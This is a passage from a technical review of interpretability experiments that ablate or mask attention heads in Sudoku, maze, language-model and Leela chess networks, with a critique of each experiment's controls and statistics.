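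If such a head helps to enforce the rule against repeated digits, removing it should raise the logits of repeats in its region. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three heads, replacing each head's output at the token that marks the end of the clues with an average over 1,280 puzzles. They measured the logits of placements that would repeat a digit in the head's region and in a region of the same type where the head did not specialise.

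| Region the head attends to | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The control is well matched because each head is compared with itself. The effect occurred in the regions predicted from the attention pictures, whereas simply disrupting the network should have made repeats more plausible in both regions. This result is better evidence for the label than the first Maia-3 experiment provided, though it covers only three heads and measures the logits of illegal placements rather than how often the model makes them.

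The result also tests the attention pattern more directly than most whole-head tests do, because the pattern predicted where the damage would occur. But a head that attended much more widely could in principle do the same job if its value vectors were informative only for its own region.

### Abstract rules in language models

Cumulative removal, in which researchers remove more and more selected heads, can reveal heads that compensate for one another when some are removed. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used it on the language model Llama3-70B. The model was given two groups of three arbitrary words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, and had to complete a third group with new words. It succeeded 95% of the time.

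Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of head do this in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads** mark each word as an A or a B, according to which other word it matches.
- **Symbolic induction heads** predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- **Retrieval heads** fetch the actual word.

They selected the heads by activation patching. For the first two kinds, they built pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but played a different role, as in "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB). They copied a head's output from one prompt into the other and measured how far the answer shifted towards the other rule's answer. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the words. The attention patterns also fitted the proposal. At the end of an example, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first word under ABA and the second under ABB.

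For each kind, they removed the highest-scoring head, then the top two, and so on through the whole network. As a control, they removed the same number of the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero when they removed the highest-scoring heads, but in the control it reached zero only after they had removed almost all heads.

Matching the layers rules out the possibility that removing any heads at that depth ruins the answer. But the control heads are those that patching had shown to matter least, so the comparison is between two extremes, as in the Othello experiment. Heads picked at random from the same layers would better show how unusual the selected heads are. The test also had no control task, so it can't show whether the selected heads are specific to abstract rules.

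Yang and colleagues describe the heads as both necessary and sufficient. Their evidence for sufficiency is that patching a head's output changes the answer in the expected way, which is weaker than showing that the model can do the task with those heads alone. The heads' labels may also need revising, though that would not change how much damage removing them does. The scores for symbolic induction heads hardly correlated with the usual measure of induction heads (r = 0.13) but correlated strongly with a measure of heads that carry a general summary of the task (r = 0.82).

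### The same signature without attention

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task with one example instead of two. Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, with attention patterns that followed the matching words. The other two kinds of head did not appear. These models seemed to apply the rule by gradually rotating the information about the two candidate words in the residual stream, so that the information about the correct word ended up where the output layer reads it.

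To test whether a model used an abstract representation of the rule, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the end of ABA examples and, separately, at the end of ABB examples. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activations on a new prompt. The "flip rate" is how often this made the model give the other rule's answer. Transformers trained with a large vocabulary had a flip rate of 100%. When every training word always played the same role, the flip rate was close to zero, although the models still answered almost perfectly on prompts like those in training. Li and Webb therefore couldn't tell from correct answers alone which method a model had learned.

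Li and Webb then trained a network without attention, an MLP that received the whole sequence at once. Its flip rate was also 100% in all five training runs. An intervention on activations can thus show that a network uses an abstract rule without showing that attention computed the rule. The tidy patterns of the three heads make it plausible that a transformer relies on attention for this, but the flip rate can't confirm it.

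Removing a whole head has the same limitation, because it removes both the attention weights and the information they carry. The experiments in Maia-3, Sudoku and Llama3-70B give good evidence that these models need particular heads, and the Othello experiment gives weaker evidence, but none of them shows that the models need the heads' attention patterns.

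## Masking and flattening attention in Sudoku and maze solvers

In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) masked or flattened the attention weights in networks that solve Sudokus and mazes, without removing any heads, and counted how many puzzles the networks still solved. Kniazev and Fijalkow had instead replaced the whole output of Sudoku heads that concentrate on a single box or on a row or column of three boxes.

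### One network with two kinds of update

The networks are recurrent, meaning that the same small transformer runs many times on one puzzle. Each cell of the grid is a position. The network keeps two vectors for every cell, z_L and z_H, and updates them in turn:

L-update: z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + x)

H-update: z_H ← f(z_H + z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle and f is the transformer, which has four layers with eight heads each. Each cycle has six updates in the order L, L, H, L, L, H. The network runs at most 16 cycles, so f can run up to 96 times before the network reads its answer from z_H.

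The letters L and H stand for "low-level" and "high-level". They come from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used two separate transformers, with L intended for fast, detailed computation and H for slow, abstract planning. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) got better results with one shared network and described the two states more plainly, with z_H as the current answer and z_L as the reasoning behind it. Shen and colleagues also use one shared network, which can tell the two kinds of update apart because only the L-updates receive the puzzle. When both kinds received it, the share of Sudokus solved fell from 60.0% to 52.1%.

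L-updates and H-updates also attend differently. A Sudoku cell's neighbourhood is the 20 other cells in its row, column or box. For cells with no rule violation in their neighbourhood, L-updates put about three quarters of their last-layer attention inside it, and H-updates about half. Both shares are above the quarter or so that equal attention over the grid would put there. When the neighbourhood contained a violation, the gap between the L and H shares shrank from 0.24 to 0.04.

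In 30×30 mazes, L-updates attended to nearer cells than H-updates did in every layer. In the last layer, L-updates typically gave each of the four adjacent cells about 0.037 more attention weight than H-updates did. Attention spread evenly over the grid would give each cell about 0.001.

### How the experiment changed the attention

For each task, Shen and colleagues took five networks that they had trained independently and gave all five the same 1,000 puzzles. They kept the trained weights fixed and changed the attention in every head and layer of the chosen kind of update, in one of four ways:

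- **Flattened:** each cell attends equally to all positions.
- **Barred:** a mask blocks the cell's neighbourhood.
- **Confined:** a mask blocks everything outside the neighbourhood.
- **Random:** a mask blocks everything outside a random set of cells of the same size.

In mazes, the neighbourhood was the 5×5 window around the cell, which contains up to 24 other cells. All the masks let each cell attend to itself and to some extra positions at the start of the sequence.

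Interventions on L changed every L-update. Interventions on H skipped the last H-update of each cycle, because the network reads its answer from that update's output, and changing it could spoil the answer directly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) provides evidence that this precaution matters. In Wang and colleagues' network, setting z_H to zero lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 6.8 points at the first of 16 steps and by 26.0 points at the last.

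The precaution also makes the comparison between L and H uneven, because an intervention on L changes four of the six updates in a cycle and an intervention on H changes only one. A smaller effect from intervening on H therefore doesn't show that the network relies less on H's attention.

The table gives the averages over the five networks, in percent.

| Change to the attention | Sudoku cells correct | Sudokus solved | Maze cells correct | Mazes solved |
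|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 55.2 | 99.0 | 71.0 |
| L flattened | 51.2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.1 |
| L barred from its neighbourhood | 53.7 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| L confined to its neighbourhood | 64.2 | 12.8 | 93.8 | 1.6 |
| L given random cells | 51.1 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 0.0 |
| H flattened | 78.5 | 36.9 | 98.9 | 67.3 |
| H barred from its neighbourhood | 59.8 | 0.8 | 98.9 | 68.5 |
| H confined to its neighbourhood | 81.7 | 51.2 | 98.6 | 55.4 |
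| L confined, H flattened | 60.4 | 4.4 | 92.0 | 0.1 |
| L flattened, H confined | 57.2 | 0.1 | 87.8 | 0.0 |
| Both flattened | 47.3 | 0.0 | 84.3 | 0.0 |

### Sudoku without selective attention

Flattening L's attention reduced the share of solved Sudokus from 55.2% to zero. The heads kept their trained value matrices and output projections, and their attention weights still summed to one, so the networks need L's attention to be selective.

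Flattening alone would leave some doubt, because it also disrupts any head that normally attends mostly to a sink and writes almost nothing. Barring L from its neighbourhood is a useful second test because it leaves the cell itself and the extra starting positions available, so a head that uses one of those as a sink can still do so. This test also reduced the share of solved puzzles to almost zero, so disturbed sinks are unlikely to be the main explanation.

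The share of correct cells gives a better idea of how much ability remained. Copying 17 clues and guessing the other 64 cells would get about 30% right, so the networks with flattened L attention, at 51.2%, kept some of their ability. Rodrigues and Kang trained a transformer that runs only once on each puzzle, and it got about 61% of cells right but solved almost no puzzles. The networks scored slightly above that 61% when L was confined to its neighbourhood, and below it after the other changes to L.

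Shen and colleagues also examined the networks' mistakes. They divided the number of cells whose digit repeated another in the same row, column or box by the number of wrong cells. This ratio can exceed one because a wrong digit can clash with several correct ones. Flattening L's attention raised it from 0.84 to 1.41.

The larger number of errors could explain part of this rise, but probably not all of it. The averages imply about 30 wrong cells in each puzzle that the intact networks failed, compared with 40 when L was flattened. The number of clashing cells in a failed puzzle rose much more, from about 25 to 56 of the 81. When intact networks fail, their wrong digits tend to mostly fit together, whereas networks with flattened L attention produce clashes across the grid. This supports the idea that L's attention helps keep digits consistent with their neighbours.

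It does not show that only L does this. Flattening H left the ratio at 0.91, which was not detectably different from the baseline. But the five networks varied widely (standard deviation 0.38), and the intervention changed only one update per cycle. Shen and colleagues did not report the ratio for networks in which H could not attend to its neighbourhood, which would be more informative.

### What the random cells add

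Confining L to its neighbourhood removes distant cells, but it also reduces the number of other cells L can attend to from 80 to 20. The random set controls for this reduction. If 20 random cells worked as well as the 20 neighbours, only the number would matter.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) used a control of this kind on models that answer questions about images. It held the total attention on the image fixed and compared attention concentrated on the places a model had attended to with equally concentrated attention at random places. The model's own places had no reliable advantage, so the choice of location could not explain the benefit of concentrating attention there.

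In Sudoku, the neighbourhood did better than random cells, with 64.2% of cells correct compared with 51.1%. But the networks varied widely, with standard deviations of 9.9 and 8.2 points, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). The 95% confidence interval for the advantage, calculated from these figures, runs from just below zero to about 26 points, so the result is compatible with a large advantage or with none. It is not evidence that location doesn't matter.

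The results for solved puzzles are also inconclusive. Confined L averaged 12.8% with a standard deviation of 13.8, so the networks must have differed greatly. A test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.11.

Two features of the comparison may have hidden a real difference. A random set of 20 cells contains five true neighbours on average, so the control keeps a quarter of the neighbours it is meant to remove. Shen and colleagues also used a test that treats the two conditions as separate samples, although the same five networks appear in both. Comparing each network with itself across conditions would remove the differences in overall ability between networks. Testing more networks would also help, as would using several random sets with no true neighbours instead of the single set that all five networks shared.

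The random control also disturbs the network more than the neighbourhood mask does, even though both sets have the same number of cells, and this difference works in the opposite direction. The neighbourhood normally holds most of L's attention in the last layer, so confining L to it magnifies the remaining weights only a little. A random set normally holds much less, so confining L to it magnifies the remaining weights more and moves the network further from the conditions it was trained on.

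The maze result is clearer. With the true neighbourhood, 93.8% of cells were correct, compared with 84.6% with the random cells (p < 0.0001). The control is also cleaner, because 24 cells drawn at random from 899 include fewer than one true neighbour on average.

### Mazes and the role of H

Most maze cells only have to be copied from the input, so a network can get nearly every cell right and still fail to solve the maze. When Rodrigues and Kang set z_H to zero at every step of Wang and colleagues' maze network, the share of correct cells fell by only 0.8 points, but the share of mazes with a valid path fell by 32.5 points. The drop in cell accuracy from 99.0% to 93.8% when L is confined to its neighbourhood is therefore serious, and only 1.6% of mazes remained solved. Attention within the neighbourhood is necessary for solving mazes but far from sufficient.

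H behaved differently in the two tasks. In mazes, neither flattening H's attention nor blocking it from the neighbourhood had a detectable effect, but confining it to the neighbourhood lowered the share of mazes solved from 71.0% to 55.4%. Shen and colleagues conclude that H's wider attention helps coordinate a complete route. If so, the H-updates they changed depend on access to distant cells but hardly on a selective pattern, since an equal average over the whole maze works nearly as well.

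The evidence for this is modest. The reported p-value of 0.033 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same averages gives about 0.07. Shen and colleagues also didn't run a random-cell control for H, so the loss could come from restricting H's attention to a few cells rather than from cutting off the distant ones.

In Sudoku, H relied heavily on its neighbourhood. Blocking H from attending to it reduced the share of puzzles solved from 55.2% to 0.8%, even though the intervention changed only one update in six and a normal H-update followed each time. Restricting H to its neighbourhood reduced the share only to 51.2%. Both kinds of update need nearby cells, so "L is local and H is global" describes the difference in their attention better than it describes what the Sudoku networks need.

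Experiments on related networks also complicate that label. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to one cell's vector and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. In both Wang and colleagues' network and Jolicoeur-Martineau's, changes within H stayed at least as local as changes within L on every task tested. In Wang and colleagues' Sudoku network, the local share was 0.374 for H and 0.371 for L. But the measure counts the disturbed cell as part of its own neighbourhood, so some of this locality may come from a cell's effect on itself rather than from information moving through attention.

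### Swapping the two patterns

Shen and colleagues also confined attention in one update while flattening it in the other, then swapped the treatments. In mazes, the model got 92.0% of cells correct with L confined and H flattened, and 87.8% with L flattened and H confined (p = 0.026). They take this as support for a division of labour between L and H, in which it matters which update has which pattern.

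A simpler explanation is that both treatments change L more often than H. They change four L-updates and one H-update in each cycle, so the change to L should largely determine the result. The single interventions support this. Confining only L left 93.8% of cells correct, and flattening only L left 87.9%. Adding the H intervention changed these figures by only 1.8 and 0.1 points. The swap therefore mostly repeats the finding that L does better with its neighbourhood than with equal attention.

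The difference is also less certain than it looks from the p-value, because Shen and colleagues report eight tests on the maze interventions without correcting for multiple comparisons. With the correction they use elsewhere in the paper, neither 0.026 nor 0.033 would have stayed below 0.05, though the main results for L would easily have remained significant.

### All heads at once, over many updates

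Each intervention on L changes 32 heads together, so the experiment can show whether L's attention patterns matter as a whole but not whether any one head's pattern does. Only a few heads might matter, or many might do the same work and compensate for each other when only one changes. Flattening one head at a time, and then progressively larger groups, would help distinguish these cases.

Changing everything repeatedly also lets errors build up. A full run contains 64 L-updates, and each starts from states that earlier altered updates helped produce. If every altered update preserved 99% of some useful quantity, only about half would remain after 64. Total failure at the end could therefore result from a small loss at each update.

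Rodrigues and Kang provide a direct example of this build-up. Setting z_L to zero at every step of Wang and colleagues' network lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 points, but doing so at any single step they tested lowered it by less than one point, so the network could recover from losing the whole state once. Shen and colleagues did not report changing L's attention in only one cycle, so it is unclear from their results whether a single update depends strongly on its attention pattern.

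Preventing either z_L or z_H from updating also reduced the share of solved puzzles to 0% in both tasks, so this measure can't rank the interventions that reach zero. Comparisons between masks are more informative because the masks share most of the side effects of interfering at every update. Keeping attention to neighbouring cells preserved more maze accuracy than keeping attention to random cells for the same number of repetitions, so accumulated error alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping attention to neighbours.

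Heads could find a cell's neighbours from position alone, because every Sudoku has the same rows, columns and boxes. Substituting patterns averaged over many puzzles would show whether L's attention has to respond to the digits. It might have to, because in the last two layers L-updates gave neighbours that were breaking a rule more weight than a general preference for the neighbourhood explains. None of the interventions removed only that extra weight.

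A network can solve most hard Sudokus without selective attention, even though the networks trained with attention need it. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with an MLP that mixes information between cells using the same weights for every puzzle. This version solved 87.4% of hard Sudokus, compared with 74.7% for the version with attention. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports a similar gap, 87.4% to 72.2%.

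### Masks on a sequence of numbers

Qi and Earls (2026), in *Attention in Krylov Space*, masked attention in a transformer that predicts Lanczos coefficients, which describe how a simple quantity in a physical system becomes more complicated as the system evolves. The transformer has three layers with four heads each. In quantum systems, later coefficients require a lot of computation, so the model uses the first 10 to predict the 11th through the 30th, one at a time.

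The attention patterns, averaged over layers and 64 sequences, had three features. The model attended strongly to the most recent coefficients, it attended more to alternate positions in a checkerboard pattern, and many positions attended to the first few coefficients. Qi and Earls tested these with three masks. One left only the last three positions visible, another let each position attend only to positions an even number of steps back, and the third hid the first three positions.

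They applied the masks after training and kept all the weights fixed, so the results concern what this trained model relies on, unlike those of Zhong and colleagues, who set the role of attention before training.

All three masks increased the prediction error on 100 new sequences, and the mask that left only the last three positions visible increased it about tenfold. Qi and Earls conclude that the model needs attention across the whole input. The result is good evidence that the model uses more than the most recent coefficients, especially since this mask still let information through from up to six positions back, two for each of the three layers.

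The comparison between masks is much weaker because they remove different numbers of positions. At position 20, the model can normally attend to 20 positions, including its own. The alternate-position mask removes 10 of these, the recent-only mask removes 17, and the early-coefficient mask removes 3. Qi and Earls did not compare each mask with one that removes the same number of randomly chosen positions, so the tenfold increase could partly reflect how many positions the mask removed rather than which ones. Hiding three positions from the middle of the sequence would more fairly test whether the first three are special.

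Errors can build up here too, because the model uses each prediction as input for the next. It also predicts the differences between neighbouring coefficients and adds them up, so a constant error of 0.01 in each difference becomes an error of 0.20 after 20 predictions. Comparing the masks on the 11th coefficient alone would avoid both problems, because the model predicts that coefficient using only exact values.

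## Cutting a single attention entry in a chess network

The experiments on Sudokus and mazes changed 32 heads at once. Jenner and colleagues instead set a single attention weight to zero in Leela, the chess network with one position per square. They wanted to know whether Leela looks ahead, meaning that it represents particular moves it is likely to make later and uses them to choose its move now. Two later studies made the same cut, one to examine longer sequences of moves and the other to examine puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

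### The puzzles

In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White puts a knight on g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. If each player's turn counts as one move, g6 is the target square of the first move and h4 is the target square of the third. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who doesn't foresee the checkmate on h4.

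The team started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. They removed every puzzle that a much weaker network could solve (390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million), because simple rules of thumb were probably enough for those. They also required the weak network to confidently predict the opponent's reply, so that there was only one third move to look for. Leela had to solve the puzzle, since a wrong answer gives no evidence of which line it might have represented. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

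After filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, up from 47%. Most of these puzzles begin with a sacrifice, like the knight sacrifice on g6.

### From one head to one number

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where Leela stores the relevant information. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that made Leela rate the winning move much lower but hardly affected the weak network's output. They then took the layer-10 vector at the third move's target square from the run on the changed board and copied it into the run on the original. This reduced the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

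They also patched the output of each head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In this head, the first move's target square often takes information from the third move's target square with a large attention weight. In the example, this is the weight from g6 to h4. It was the largest of the head's 4,096 attention entries in 29.8% of puzzles, whereas an entry picked at random would be the largest in about 0.02%. Since Leela scores a move using only the squares where the piece starts and lands, information about h4 must reach one of those squares to affect the knight move.

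Jenner and colleagues then set this entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

A log-odds reduction of r divides the odds by e^r, so a probability p becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)e^r)

For r = 1.5, the odds fall by a factor of about 4.5:

| Probability before the cut | Probability after |
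|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 81% |

Leela gave the right move a probability of at least 50% in every puzzle. A move that started above 82% would stay above 50% after a reduction of 1.5, so it would still be Leela's first choice. The 10% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the cut changed Leela's move. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects tended to be large where they occurred, often taking the top move from 50% or 60% down to about 10%, but that some puzzles showed practically no effect.

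The 4,095 other entries used for comparison include all the other links into the first move's target square, so the special entry doesn't matter just because it feeds a square that Leela uses to score the move. But where this entry holds most of that square's attention weight, zeroing it also removes most of what the head writes there. Keeping the weight and replacing only the value vector from h4 with one from another board would test more directly whether the information from h4 matters.

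In the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, however, zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than zeroing the special one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions.

They also trained a probe that scores pairs of squares in the same way as an attention head. Given the first move's target square, it found the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. Jenner told Filan that ablating the probe's direction by subtracting it from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but that random changes could do similar harm. The cut in L12H12 is better evidence because comparable cuts elsewhere did little.

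### Heads that follow a piece's moves

L12H12 would carry information from the third move back to the first. Jenner and colleagues suspected that the knight, bishop and rook heads they had found by eye complemented it. For example, if a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there.

They tested this on puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third move, so that the third move has consequences to work out. They zeroed the entries that carry information out of the third move's target square, in all heads for the piece that makes the move. In each head, they kept the entry that links back to the square the piece would come from, so that Leela could still represent the move itself. The log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

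This intervention is far bigger than the cut in L12H12. For a rook, it removes 63 entries in each of the 29 rook heads, or 1,827 in all, so the 60% and the 10% are not comparable. One control made the cut at the same square in heads for other pieces, and another made it at a random square. Neither had much effect, so the damage depends on both the heads and the square. This is better evidence for the heads' labels than pictures of their attention patterns could provide.

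The random square is a fairly weak control, though, because most squares have little to do with the winning line. A square that matters now but not on the third move, such as one with a piece under attack, would be a stronger control. The experiment also covers only three kinds of piece. Jenner and colleagues left out king heads because too few puzzles involved king moves, and pawn heads because different heads seemed to handle advances and captures. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that Leela combines rook and bishop heads instead.

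### Longer lines and other kinds of position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. The first target square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because both players move to g6 and then the rook goes to h4. Patching one head at a time gave different results for the four types of three-move puzzle.

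| Type | What happens | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | The opponent captures the piece, and the player recaptures | L11H10, L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures there | None |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None |

This explains much of the exception that Jenner and colleagues found. L12H12 is important for one type of position, which their filter made very common. Even within the 112 puzzles, cutting the entry from the third to the first target square did more damage when the line ended in checkmate.

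Patching L11H10 and L11H13 affected some puzzles, but cutting their attention entries between the target squares did very little, which shows why it helps to distinguish a head from its entries. Leela may depend on these heads in such positions, but apparently not to carry information from a future move to an earlier one. L12H17 and L13H3 do seem to carry that information. L12H17 matters more in lines that do not end in checkmate, so it may complement L12H12.

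Cruz also found that in five-move puzzles of type 11223, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's target square to the first's. More generally, a future move mattered most when the two moves before it landed on the same square and it landed elsewhere, less when all three landed on different squares, and least when it landed on the same square as the move just before it. This order was the same for the third and fifth moves, which suggests a mechanism that doesn't depend on how far ahead the moves are.

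For the seventh move, the ordering held only partly. The probe found the move's target square only slightly more often than a probe on an untrained network, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz thinks this is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Some shorter lines were also exceptions, such as type 12334, where L12H12 carried information from the third move although the rule predicted the fifth. The rule came from the same puzzles it describes, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

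None of this shows that Leela compares different lines. Jenner and colleagues call such comparison search and distinguish it from look-ahead along a single line. Cruz looked for signs of search in 609 puzzles where Leela had no clear preference between two first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. One would expect this if Leela compared the two lines, but the effects were small, and each of the four puzzle types Cruz reports contained 36 to 111 puzzles.

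Cruz also noticed that when the best line led to checkmate but Leela preferred another move, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the mating line.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies this kind of failure systematically. It reads off Leela's preferred move after each layer, as Litman did with Maia-3. In many puzzles, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles, the right move is the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end. The paper keeps 8,648 of these after applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. It also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board.

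The same cut in L12H12 suggests that look-ahead still works in the forgotten puzzles, so its failure would not explain the forgetting. The cut lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles, as it had in the solved ones. In one forgotten checkmate, the right move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Cutting the single entry had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together in 61.6% of forgotten puzzles. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in puzzles where neither cut did much, the single entry would have the larger effect about half the time by chance. The size of the effects is more informative than how often one exceeds the other.

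A better test uses the second-to-last layer, where the network still solves many forgotten puzzles. The paper first selected puzzles in which look-ahead seemed to be present, meaning that patching the third move's target square did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares. In 2,068 of these puzzles, the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them. The table compares this with the controls. "Both heads" means that the same link was cut in L12H12 and L13H3, and the last two rows drop the look-ahead requirement.

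| Entries set to zero | Puzzles | Right move no longer on top | Log-odds down by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12H12, third to first target | 2,068 | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| L12H12, all other entries | 2,068 | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| L12H12, strongest other entry | 2,068 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Both heads, third to first target | 2,068 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Both heads, strongest other entries | 2,068 | 7.5% | 1.7% |
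| Both heads, third to first target | 3,781 | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Both heads, strongest other entries | 3,781 | 8.4% | 1.9% |

The controls change the top move fairly often because the right move usually has only a small lead at this layer, where its median probability is 0.39. The special entry stands out more on a stricter measure, large drops in log-odds. Cutting it causes such a drop in 14.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the strongest other entry. Cutting that other entry also removes a large weight, so this control partly addresses the worry about removing a large weight.

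Cutting both heads does considerably more damage than cutting L12H12 alone. L13H3 therefore partly backs up L12H12, and testing either head alone underestimates how much Leela relies on this information. The paper calls its rates lower bounds because the information may also travel by other routes. But the controls show that some of the changes would have happened with any cut of this kind, so the raw 29.9% is not strictly a lower bound on how often look-ahead is necessary.

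The effect is concentrated in puzzles that another intervention had already marked as sensitive to the third move. The figures imply that, among the 1,713 puzzles the first selection left out, cutting both heads stopped the network from ranking the right move first in about 17%, compared with about 9% for the control.

### Used in the computation but not decisive

In forgotten puzzles, the entry affects how much probability Leela gives the right move, but Leela plays a wrong move with or without it. An experimenter who counted only how many of these puzzles Leela solved would have found no effect from the cut and might have concluded that Leela doesn't use the entry. A component can contribute to a computation even when something else in the network overrides the result.

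*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* finds that much of that loss happens after the last attention layer. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first at that point, so the final MLP must demote it. The rejected solutions mostly look risky, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela instead plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. The paper proposes that Leela has learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in ordinary games but wrong in these positions.

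The paper tested this by steering Leela with a fixed vector added to its activations. The vector pointed opposite to the direction that made Leela favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, which was calculated from positions in general play. The best setting, chosen on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, added a vector half as long as a typical activation at layer 13 and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

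That percentage is hard to interpret on its own. Leela fails every forgotten puzzle by definition, so no change could lower its score there, and pushing it towards risk should help on a set made up largely of sacrifices. The 10,000 general puzzles are a more balanced test. Steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost, and steering in random directions had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures.

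It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers solutions that look-ahead had found, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer. Those puzzles had no earlier top-ranked solution to recover, so steering must also have made good moves more likely in some other way.

The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Leela's policy is trained to match how often a tree search visits each move. On the forgotten puzzles, that search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Leela would therefore have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training.

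### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns

A reader of Jenner and colleagues' post about their results objected that Leela might only recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8, g8 is covered, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it could learn the exceptions, such as when a bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also need information about whether h4 is available, so cutting the link from h4 to g6 would harm it just as it harms Leela, even if it never played out the moves.

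On this view, looking ahead differs from recognising patterns in how widely it generalises. A network that looks ahead can combine familiar moves into a kind of tactic that was not in its training data, while one that recognises patterns needs training examples of that kind of tactic, including the ways it can fail.

Jenner replied that there is a continuum between the two. A network might have learned the pattern only for those exact squares, or also for its mirror image, for any checkmate by a rook, or for any trapped piece. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that the attention heads are evidence against very narrow patterns, because the same heads do similar work across a broad range of positions. The critic answered that the objection didn't require a sharp boundary, because some networks clearly on the pattern side would give the same experimental results.

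The critic is right that the ablation tests only whether information about the third move's square has to reach the first, which both accounts predict. Cruz's findings are also mixed. The same ordering for the third and fifth moves suggests a reusable mechanism, but the dependence on sacrifices and checkmates suggests one tied to certain kinds of tactic. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

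The critic later tried to distinguish the two accounts using Leela's estimated chance of winning. A player who finds a forced checkmate should become confident of winning. On 1,895 composed chess problems with exactly one winning move, Leela chose that move slightly more than half the time. But its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% on the checkmates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% on those it missed.

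Jenner suspected that these problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck. Filtering with a weak network is meant to remove such cases. On puzzles filtered that way, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports an average winning chance of 63.0% for the ones Leela solves and 21.6% for the ones it forgets. The wider gap fits Jenner's explanation, although Leela may also rate the solved positions higher for other reasons. The low figure for forgotten puzzles is some evidence against the claim that Leela has worked out their solutions, since it rates a loss as more likely than a win until the winning move is played. The paper responds that this estimate predicts how a game will go under Leela's own kind of play, which would often miss the move.

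A more decisive test would control the training data. The critic suggested training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate, with one type of tactic left out of the checkmate examples but kept in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves and recognise the mate anyway. Jenner and the critic still disagreed about what success would mean. Jenner expected a network to manage this for a narrow tactic simply because the two predictions share most of their computation.

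### Effects in a minority of puzzles

Jenner and colleagues set the exact thresholds of their filter by looking at puzzles, without tuning them on their experimental results. But early results did lead them to filter with a weak network. Their post says that effects on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often small, and that the filter immediately made them cleaner. This was a reasonable way to find a mechanism, but the effect sizes apply only to the filtered puzzles. They add that the mechanisms seemed "much less prevalent in random states".

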